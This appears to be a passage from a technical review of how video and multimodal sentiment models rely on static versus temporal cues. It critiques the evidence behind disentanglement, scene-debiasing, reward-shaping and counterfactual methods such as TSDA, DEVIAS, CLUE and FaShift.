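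### Encoded but hardly used

The leakage column in the table comes from a different test. Gheisari and Genovesio freeze the encoder and train one classifier to predict the action from the static code and another to predict the person from the dynamic code. Average leakage is the mean of their accuracies:

$$\text{leakage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Acc}_{s \to \text{action}} + \mathrm{Acc}_{d \to \text{person}}\right).$$

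Guessing would give about 8%, so DiViD's 70% means at least one of its codes contains a lot of information about the wrong factor. DiViD subtracts the first frame's features, as Berman and colleagues do, and also penalises the squared dot product of the codes to reduce their overlap. But two codes can be perpendicular, with a dot product of zero, and still both identify the same person.

Berman and colleagues ran two leakage tests on MUG, a set of videos of 52 people making six facial expressions. In the first, they trained a classifier on the code itself. In the second, they decoded the code together with a randomly drawn partner code, then checked whether the unwanted factor was visible in the resulting video.

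| Model | Expression, read from static code | Expression, seen in video | Person, read from dynamic code | Person, seen in video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-DSVAE | 76.3% | 29.9% | 26.3% | 3.8% |
| SPYL | 68.8% | 27.7% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Berman and colleagues | 45.1% | 20.9% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

All three static codes contain a lot of information about expression, but little of it shows in the video. In Berman and colleagues' model, the static code may contain this information partly because it comes from the first frame, and a single frame can show a smile. The decoder mostly uses the dynamic code for expression.

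The random dynamic code carries its own expression, so the second test is a conflict test. The decoder might rely more on the static code if the dynamic code contained little information about expression. Information that one decoder does not use can also matter later, for instance if someone trains a new classifier on the static code.

Showing that an encoded factor affects a clip classifier's output requires an intervention. Researchers can remove units, as Kowal and colleagues did, or replace part of the representation and check whether the output changes, as Primus and Widmer did with the order of sounds.

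### When the judge takes a shortcut

*DiffSDA* concluded that the classifier usually used to score swaps on MUG relies partly on identity to recognise expressions. The classifier is over 99% accurate on the dataset's test clips, but it mislabelled the expression in some swapped clips even though the face closely matched the one that supplied the movement. This makes the scores less reliable, because scoring a swap with a classifier assumes that it recognises the action or expression whoever performs it.

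They show only two such cases, and they had a reason to question the judge, since it gave *DiffSDA* 81.2% and the model of Berman and colleagues 86.9%. But the explanation is plausible. The judge also identifies the person, so it must have been trained on the test subjects and could have learned how each of them smiles. A swap can give one person another's smile, which no ordinary test clip does. The judge may therefore score a good swap as a failure, which could partly explain DiViD's low action scores.

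*DiffSDA* proposes two measures that need no labels. One checks movement by comparing the positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth. The other checks identity with a face-recognition network. On MUG, the average landmark error was 0.80 for *DiffSDA* and 1.12 for the model of Berman and colleagues. Landmark positions also depend on face shape, so the researchers tested every model on the same pairs of clips.

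### More than two factors

A model can separate static from dynamic information without separating the factors within each. The benchmark by Barami and colleagues tests for this finer separation with six methods, six datasets and up to ten measures. One test swaps a single factor, such as hair colour, and checks whether only that factor changes. In one example, MGP-VAE turned a cartoon character's hair green instead of the intended purple.

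SKD, an earlier method, had the highest average score (0.87 out of 1) for exchanging all static or all dynamic information at once, but it averaged only 0.69 for exchanging individual factors. It also had the lowest score, 0.14, on a measure of whether each group of numbers in the code affects only one factor. Most of this mixing of factors did not show up when SKD was tested on only two factors, static and dynamic.

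Barami and colleagues' own method, SSM-SKD, scored best or tied for best on every dataset, with overall scores of 0.95 on cartoon characters, 0.55 on synthetic melodies and 0.42 on air-quality records. A plain VAE matched it on the air-quality data. When they trained SSM-SKD on real videos of people talking, the output was blurry, and swapping a person's sex also changed other factors, such as the background. This is discouraging for sentiment analysis, which uses similar videos.

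Real videos rarely come with labels for every factor, so Barami and colleagues used a vision-language model as the judge. On 100 clips, it matched human labels for sex every time, for background 92% of the time and for shirt colour 63% of the time. On two synthetic datasets, its ranking of the methods closely matched the ranking based on true labels.

This human check covered only static factors, and movement may be harder to judge. Vision-language models often identify an action from its background, so one used as a judge could decide that a swap failed to transfer the movement only because the scenery suggested a different action.

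## Retraining models to depend less on static cues

If relying on static cues causes models to fail on shifted tests, training that reduces this reliance should make them fail less. Retraining can therefore test whether it does. But retraining usually changes other things too, such as the number of parameters, and anything that makes a model better in general will probably also raise its score on a shifted test.

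Suppose a sentiment network is right on 85% of ordinary clips and 65% of clips in which a shortcut no longer predicts the label. A method that changes these scores to 84% and 75% has probably reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut, because the gap shrank from 20 points to 9 while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. If the scores rise to 88% and 68% instead, the gap is still 20 points, and the improvement may come from a better text encoder. A gain on ordinary clips alone is much weaker evidence of reduced reliance, because the shortcut still works on those clips and a network that stopped using it would normally do slightly worse.

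Consistency training passes this kind of test when researchers have planted the cue and so know the shortcut. The effects are often smaller on natural video. For example, StaticDropout greatly increased the share of dynamic units but barely raised accuracy.

### How TSDA separates the two kinds of information

Meng and colleagues built their network, Temporal-Spatial Decouple before Act (TSDA), on the claim that static context dominates training. Their term "spatial information" roughly means the static factor. For each channel (text, video and sound), one encoder produces a temporal representation for every moment, and another produces a set of static representations, which can represent patches of the picture, segments of sound or phrases. Both encoders are small additions to the same underlying network, so both can access everything in the clip.

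TSDA then combines the channels by attention, in which each representation draws on others according to their relevance. It does this separately for temporal and static representations. With $f$ standing for either kind,

$$\tilde{H}^{(f)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^{(f)} K^{(f)\top}}{\sqrt{d_f}} + \log M^{(f)}\right) V^{(f)}.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned transformations of the representations, and the mask $M$ is 1 for pairs of the same kind and 0 for mixed pairs. Since $\log 0$ is minus infinity, mixed pairs get no weight. For example, a pause in the voice can combine with a change of expression, but not with the look of the room. Pooling then reduces each stream to one summary, $Z^{(t)}$ for the temporal stream and $Z^{(s)}$ for the static one.

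The mask keeps the streams apart but doesn't determine what each contains. Two further losses are meant to do that. For the purity loss, a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a representation came from the temporal stream:

$$\text{purity loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_u[\log D(u)] - \mathbb{E}_v[\log(1 - D(v))],$$

where $u$ is a representation from the temporal stream and $v$ is one from the static stream.

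The decorrelation loss penalises overlap between the summaries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decorr}} = \lambda_c \cos^2(Z^{(t)}, Z^{(s)}) + \lambda_h\, \mathrm{HSIC}(Z^{(t)}, Z^{(s)}).$$

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures statistical dependence of any form, not only linear correlation.

The purity loss rewards the encoders for making the streams easy to tell apart, but this doesn't guarantee that the streams are pure. The encoders could add a fixed marker to every temporal representation while both streams still encode the speaker's identity. The decorrelation loss discourages this duplication, but it doesn't determine which stream should keep the speaker's identity.

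Finally, a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight each summary gets:

$$\hat{Z} = g\, U_t Z^{(t)} + (1 - g)\, U_s Z^{(s)}, \qquad g = \sigma(w^\top \phi + b).$$

The gate's input $\phi$ contains both summaries, their disagreement $d = 1 - \cos(Z^{(t)}, Z^{(s)})$, and the discriminator's highest confidence for each stream. To calibrate the gate, Meng and colleagues shuffle the time order or replace the static summary with another, and penalise the gate for giving the corrupted factor a high weight.

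The paper's stated total loss omits the gate penalty. It consists of the sentiment prediction loss, the purity loss, the decorrelation loss and a term that discourages overlap between the projections $U_t$ and $U_s$. The paper also gives no formula or weight for the gate penalty, so it is unclear whether the reported models used it.

The gate would also have trouble detecting a static swap. A swapped summary is a normal summary of another clip, so only a mismatch with the temporal summary can reveal the swap. Because the gate adds up its inputs with fixed weights, it can detect a mismatch only through $d$. But the decorrelation loss pushes the cosine towards zero for every clip, and so pushes $d$ towards 1 whether or not the two summaries come from the same clip.

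### What TSDA's scores show

TSDA beat every earlier model in the comparison on MOSI. When the channels were not aligned in time, it correctly sorted 48.5% of MOSI clips into seven sentiment classes, compared with 47.8% for EMOE, the next best. On MOSEI, its 54.9% beat EMOE's 53.9% but tied with ConFEDE, another earlier model, whose average error was slightly lower (0.523 against 0.527). With only two classes, TSDA led EMOE by 1.1 points on MOSI and 0.9 on MOSEI. The 0.7-point lead on MOSI with seven classes amounts to about five of the 686 test clips, and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs.

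These are all ordinary tests. Meng and colleagues report no scores for any model under a temporal shuffle or a static swap, so the results can't show that TSDA depends less on static factors than EMOE does.

The tests with parts of the network removed come closer to the claim:

| Version of TSDA | MOSI, seven classes | MOSEI, seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 48.5% | 54.9% |
| Without the temporal stream | 46.0% | 52.5% |
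| Without the static stream | 46.8% | 53.0% |
| Without separating the two | 45.7% | 52.2% |
| Without sound | 44.8% | 51.0% |
| Without video | 44.4% | 50.4% |
| Without language | 35.2% | 39.6% |

Meng and colleagues point out that removing the temporal stream lowers performance more than removing the static one, which they say fits their view that brief changes often carry sentiment. The difference on MOSI is 0.8 points, or five or six clips. Removing language lowers performance by 13.3 points, so the network's performance depends far more on which channel is removed than on which stream is.

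The fourth row is the most favourable to the claim. A network that mixes both kinds of information does about as well as one with no temporal stream, as one would expect if static information kept the network from using temporal information. But the MOSI score drops by roughly one to three points whenever anything is removed from the network, including any one of the extra losses, so this row may only reflect better tuning of the full design.

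The gate seems to contribute very little. In a separate comparison on MOSI, adding the two summaries gave 47.8% and the gate gave 47.9%, a difference of less than one clip. Meng and colleagues also plot the representations, coloured by sentiment, and say that static cues dominate without the separate attention. Such a plot can show how well the network sorts clips by sentiment, but not which cues it used.

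### The follow-up

In April 2026, an overlapping team, Meng, Luo and colleagues, proposed a different diagnosis in *Mitigating Shared-Private Branch Imbalance via Dual-Branch Rebalancing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*. They consider networks that divide each channel into a part shared with the other channels and a private part. They argue that repetitive patterns from one dominant channel fill the shared part, while the private parts gradually become alike. Their model, DBR, keeps the separation into two streams but applies it only to the shared part.

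The second stream is no longer clearly static, because DBR computes it with attention over the whole sequence and keeps one representation per moment. The paper describes this stream as capturing how the parts of a sequence relate to each other, which can include order.

DBR's seven-class accuracy was 49.3% on MOSI and 55.6% on MOSEI, slightly above TSDA's. Its average error on MOSI was 0.681 on a scale from −3 to +3. The comparison lists TSDA's error as 0.698, but the original TSDA paper reported 0.680 for unaligned channels, so DBR may not have improved on that measure. Removing the two-stream separation raised DBR's error to 0.726, and removing the module that protects the private features raised it to 0.732.

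The evidence for the new diagnosis is that clips with higher imbalance scores had lower accuracy, but the difficulty of the clips could explain both. The follow-up doesn't report any shifted tests either, so neither paper tests the original claim about static dominance.

### Training a network not to recognise the scene

Action recognition researchers have tested their methods more directly. An early example, *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019), added two losses to ordinary training. The first trains a scene classifier to identify the type of place from the network's features, while training the network to produce features that make the classifier fail. The second trains the network to make its action predictions as uncertain as possible when the people in a clip are blanked out. The videos had no scene labels, so these came from a network trained on photographs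 of places.

The method removed most of the scene information available to a classifier, whose accuracy at naming the scene fell from 29.7% to 2.9% (chance is 0.3%). After further training on other datasets, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF101, from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB51, and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48.

Choi and colleagues found that the relative improvement was larger on datasets where the action is harder to predict from the scene, with a correlation of −0.90. This correlation depends on how one measures improvement, which weakens it as evidence that the gains came from reduced scene reliance. On Diving48, accuracy rose from 18.0% to 20.5%, which is a relative gain of 14% but removes only 3% of the errors. On UCF101, one extra percentage point removes 6% of the errors. Measured by the share of errors removed, Diving48 gained least. The correlation is also based on seven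 data points from three datasets.

### Separating the action from the scene

DEVIAS, the model by Bae and colleagues, keeps scene information but stores it separately. It has two learned slots that compete for each patch of the video. If $M(n,k)$ is the match between patch $n$ and slot $k$, the slot's share of the patch is

$$A(n,k) = \frac{e^{M(n,k)}}{\sum_i e^{M(n,i)}}.$$

Each patch's shares add up to 1, so a patch that goes mostly to the action slot contributes little to the scene slot. Training also requires the action slot to predict the person's outline, averaged over time. Without this requirement, the two slots could still divide the clip by relying on the usual pairing of actions and scenes.

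Kobayashi and colleagues manipulate time instead of outlines. They train a second stream on clips with shuffled frames or a single repeated frame, so that it has to rely on static cues. The main stream learns features that are statistically independent of the second stream's, as measured by HSIC, and in some versions it is also trained to fail at identifying the scene.

The table compares both methods with ordinary training. For DEVIAS, the shifted clips from UCF101 and Kinetics-400 are SCUBA clips, which show people pasted onto new backgrounds. The shifted clips from HVU are real videos with unfamiliar pairs of action and scene. For Kobayashi and colleagues, the shifted clips are HAT's clips with swapped backgrounds, and the results are for the version of their method with shuffled or frozen input and a delayed scene loss.

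| Method and dataset | Ordinary clips, before | After | Shifted clips, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEVIAS, UCF101 | 92.9% | 90.1% | 16.7% | 39.4% |
| DEVIAS, Kinetics-400 | 76.8% | 77.3% | 45.6% | 54.6% |
| DEVIAS, HVU | 82.5% | 83.5% | 34.9% | 36.2% |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, UCF101 | 91.8% | 91.6% | 19.6% | 25.5% |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, Temporal-32 | 80.9% | 73.9% | 9.6% | 14.6% |

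The UCF101 results provide evidence that TSDA lacks. Accuracy rose a lot on shifted clips but stayed level or fell slightly on ordinary clips, so a general improvement can't explain the gain.

The HVU row is a reason for caution because DEVIAS gained only 1.3 points on unfamiliar combinations in real videos, about the same as on familiar ones. Much of its advantage on SCUBA may come from learning to outline people, since SCUBA's clips use people cut out along such outlines. Without the outline task, its accuracy on one set of SCUBA clips fell from 40.1% to 31.6%. The action slot could also rely on a person's pose or clothing, which are static.

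Bae and colleagues also tested how well the action and scene features were separated. They gave a classifier action features as labelled examples and tested it on scene features, and its accuracy fell almost to chance. This could mean either that the scene features contained no information about the action or that they stored the same information in different coordinates. Training a new classifier to predict the action from the scene features alone would distinguish these cases.

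On Temporal-32, ordinary accuracy fell by 7 points, and by 11 in another version. These drops are harder to explain, because Temporal-32 consists of the 32 Kinetics classes for which people most need frames in the right order, so reducing reliance on static cues should lower accuracy only slightly. Perhaps the independence loss also removed useful dynamic information, or the network had relied on static cues even for these classes.

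The independence of the streams also didn't reliably indicate how much a model relied on static cues. On Temporal-32, the version with the most independent streams kept 73.5% of its accuracy when the clips showed only the background. The version in the table had less independent streams, with an HSIC value more than twice as high, but kept only 66.5%. Since TSDA's decorrelation loss also uses HSIC, a low value for TSDA wouldn't show that it relies less on static cues.

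### Rewarding a model for using order

For models that answer questions about video, several methods reward a difference between ordered and shuffled frames. Most build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *Video-R1* (2025) added a bonus for correct answers when the model does better on a question with ordered frames than with shuffled ones. *Reasoning as Intersection* (2026) uses a similar bonus:

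$$R_{\text{temp}} = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ordered}} \ge \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shuffled}} \text{ and the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This formula gives the bonus for a tie, so a model that ignores frame order and does equally well on shuffled frames would receive it for every correct answer.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem that affects even a strict version. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every correct answer in the group gets the same bonus $C$, the result is

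$$\frac{(1 + C)(c_i - \bar{c})}{(1 + C)\,\sigma_c} = \frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c}.$$

The bonus cancels, though not exactly when the model is also rewarded for other things, such as the format of its answer. In that case, the bonus mainly makes correctness count for more relative to format, whichever cues the model used.

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models*, subtract the reward for an answer based on shuffled frames, $r(\hat{y})$, from the reward for each answer based on ordered ones, $r(y)$:

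$$r_T(y) = r(y) - r(\hat{y}).$$

To keep this from cancelling within a group, they normalise over a whole batch of questions. That may still not reward the model for using order. If the model can answer a question correctly from shuffled frames, correct answers earn 0 and wrong ones −1, instead of 1 and 0, ignoring the small format reward. A correct answer still earns 1 more than a wrong one, the same as when the question requires order.

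In this kind of training, subtracting the same number from every answer's reward is known to leave the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of the answers add up to 1. Xu and colleagues report better accuracy on five first-person video benchmarks. The improvement could come from the batch normalisation itself, which gives less weight to questions on which nearly all the sampled answers agree.

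Du and colleagues' alternative also trains the model on its answers to an altered video. A language model reads each question and decides whether reversing or mirroring the clip should change the answer. Answers about a reversed clip earn a reward for differing from the original answer if the question is whether a door opens or closes, and for matching it if the question is about the door's colour. These rewards differ between sampled answers, so they don't cancel.

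The trained models did better on pairs of matched videos that require different answers, and on rearranged segments, which the training had not included. A model could earn some of the reward just by detecting that a clip runs backwards and changing its answer. Separately recorded pairs, in which both videos run forwards, are therefore a better test than reversed clips. Such checks matter because training on ordering tasks in Sadhu and Cooper's study raised scores without giving ordered frames a clear advantage.

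### Balancing the channels

Gradient-balancing methods address modality reliance. They adjust training so that a channel the network learns quickly doesn't hold back the others, for instance by changing the size of each channel's updates. A recent method, by Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VCMM*, changes the momentum, which controls how much each update depends on earlier ones:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta) g_t.$$

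Here $g_t$ is the current gradient. A high $\beta$ smooths out noise but reacts slowly when the gradient really changes. VCMM estimates the noise and the real change in each channel during training and sets a separate $\beta$ for each channel. It estimates the noise from the difference between the gradients of two halves of the same batch.

On CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions, accuracy was 63.2% with the better single channel, 63.6% with simple joint training, 66.1% with an earlier balancing method called OGM, and 85.6% with VCMM. The video part's accuracy kept rising during VCMM training without harming the audio part.

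Gu and colleagues report only ordinary benchmark scores, which don't show whether the model relies less on static cues. The video part may have improved by learning how particular actors look when angry. Other methods did clearly worse on CREMA-D when Burenko and Vetrov retested them on unseen actors.

### Counterfactual and causal sentiment models

In sentiment analysis the dominant channel is usually text, and some methods try to remove only its misleading part. In the MOSEI training data, "movie" appears more often in negative clips than in positive ones, so a network may score a clip as more negative because of that word. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, train a text-only model alongside the multimodal one. Their method, CLUE, then subtracts an estimate of what the text alone would have predicted:

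$$\text{score} = h(Y_t, Y_m) - \tau\, h(Y_t, Y_{m^*}).$$

$Y_t$ and $Y_m$ are the scores from the text-only and multimodal models, $h$ combines them, $Y_{m^*}$ is a learned constant that replaces the multimodal scores, and $\tau$ sets how much to subtract. Suppose the combined scores are 1.0 for positive and 1.2 for negative, while the text alone gives 0.2 and 0.8. With $\tau = 1$, the subtraction leaves 0.8 and 0.4, so the prediction changes from negative to positive.

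To build a shifted test, Sun and colleagues used a search algorithm that repeatedly exchanged examples between two sets until words had very different links to sentiment in each. These are the results on MOSEI for telling negative clips from the rest:

| Model | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| MAG-BERT | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| MAG-BERT with CLUE | 84.6% | 78.3% |
| MISA | 82.2% | 74.5% |
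| MISA with CLUE | 84.5% | 77.2% |
| Self-MM | 83.7% | 74.7% |
| Self-MM with CLUE | 84.5% | 77.8% |

CLUE improved results on both the ordinary and shifted tests. The gap between them shrank by about 2 points for two of the models but hardly at all for MISA. However, Sun and colleagues apply the subtraction only on the shifted test, so the two sets of results come from different predictions. The table therefore can't show how the subtraction affects performance on ordinary clips. To decide when to apply it, a user would have to know in advance which kind of clips to expect.

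CLUE also doesn't separate static from dynamic information. A review's topic is static, so discounting the word "movie" reduces reliance on one static cue. But the text-only model can also respond to the order of opinions, which is dynamic, and the subtraction would discount that too.

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention*, try to address misleading cues in every channel. Their network, MMCI, divides each connection between representations into a "causal" part and a "shortcut" part. They then add the shortcut part of other clips to the causal part of the current one and train the network to give the same correct answer. This would amount to swapping static content inside the network if the shortcut part contained the static factors.

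Nothing in MMCI's training ensures that the shortcut part captures shortcuts. MMCI trains this part to predict every sentiment class equally, whereas a real shortcut predicts the label well in the training data. A predictor that assigns equal probability to every class for every clip would also minimize this loss, whatever the shortcut part contains.

On the shifted version of MOSI, MMCI scored 83.3% at telling positive clips from negative ones. ITHP, a model without such a correction, scored 81.3%, and CLUE scored 79.9%. MMCI led ITHP by 1.1 points on the ordinary test, so its advantage grew by about 1 point under the shift. The shifted test contains only 12 videos, which makes a difference this small unreliable. ITHP's lead over CLUE shows that a model can do better on a shifted test without any attempt to remove shortcuts.

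### Keeping the static factors that help

One objection to these methods is that static cues are often informative, as water is for swimming, so a network that learns to ignore them will make more mistakes on ordinary clips. This may partly explain why DEVIAS lost 2.8 points on UCF101 and Kobayashi and colleagues lost 7 points on Temporal-32. DEVIAS lets later users decide how much to rely on the scene.

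Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Invariance*, try to make that decision automatically for each factor. Their method, FaShift, splits a trained sentiment network's representation into six or eight factors and treats each speaker as a separate environment. It takes a clip from one speaker and finds another speaker's clips that are most similar in all the other factors. It then replaces the factor under test with the average from those clips and measures how far the prediction moves. Over many pairs of speakers, the instability of factor $k$ is

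$$V_k = \frac{\mathrm{Std}(\Delta_k)}{\mathrm{Mean}(\Delta_k) + \epsilon},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change in the prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. On MOSI and MOSEI, FaShift removes a factor if $\Delta_k$ is at most 0.2. It keeps a factor unchanged if the effect is larger and $V_k$ is at most 0.6, and reduces its weight if $V_k$ is higher. A factor with an average effect of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would stay, because $V_k$ is 0.2. With a standard deviation of 0.4, $V_k$ would be 0.8, and the factor would lose some of its weight.

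| Dataset and test | All factors kept | Same reduced weight for all | Selective weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEI, ordinary | 84.6% | 83.8% | 88.2% |
| MOSEI, shifted | 74.1% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| CH-SIMS (Chinese), ordinary | 75.9% | 75.5% | 83.3% |
| CH-SIMS (Chinese), shifted | 70.3% | 70.5% | 73.7% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that factors need different treatment. The selective weights did better on every test, but the gains don't look like the result of less reliance on shortcuts. On CH-SIMS, the weights added 7.4 points on ordinary clips and only 3.4 on shifted ones, so the gap between the tests grew. The large rise in ordinary accuracy is also surprising, because FaShift freezes the network before it reweights the factors. A network trained with every factor at full strength would normally perform close to its best with the factors left at full strength.

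The method also can't detect a shortcut that works for all the training speakers. If "movie" is associated with negative reviews for every speaker, its effect will look stable and FaShift will keep it. The shifted tests for MOSI and MOSEI change this kind of link between words and sentiment, but FaShift finds shortcuts by comparing speakers.

One of the six factors varied much more between speakers than the others did. Hu and colleagues suggest it may encode how particular people behave or express themselves, but they did not check this against the recordings. Converting a clip to another voice and measuring which factors change would show whether any factor encodes timbre and how much the sentiment score depends on it.
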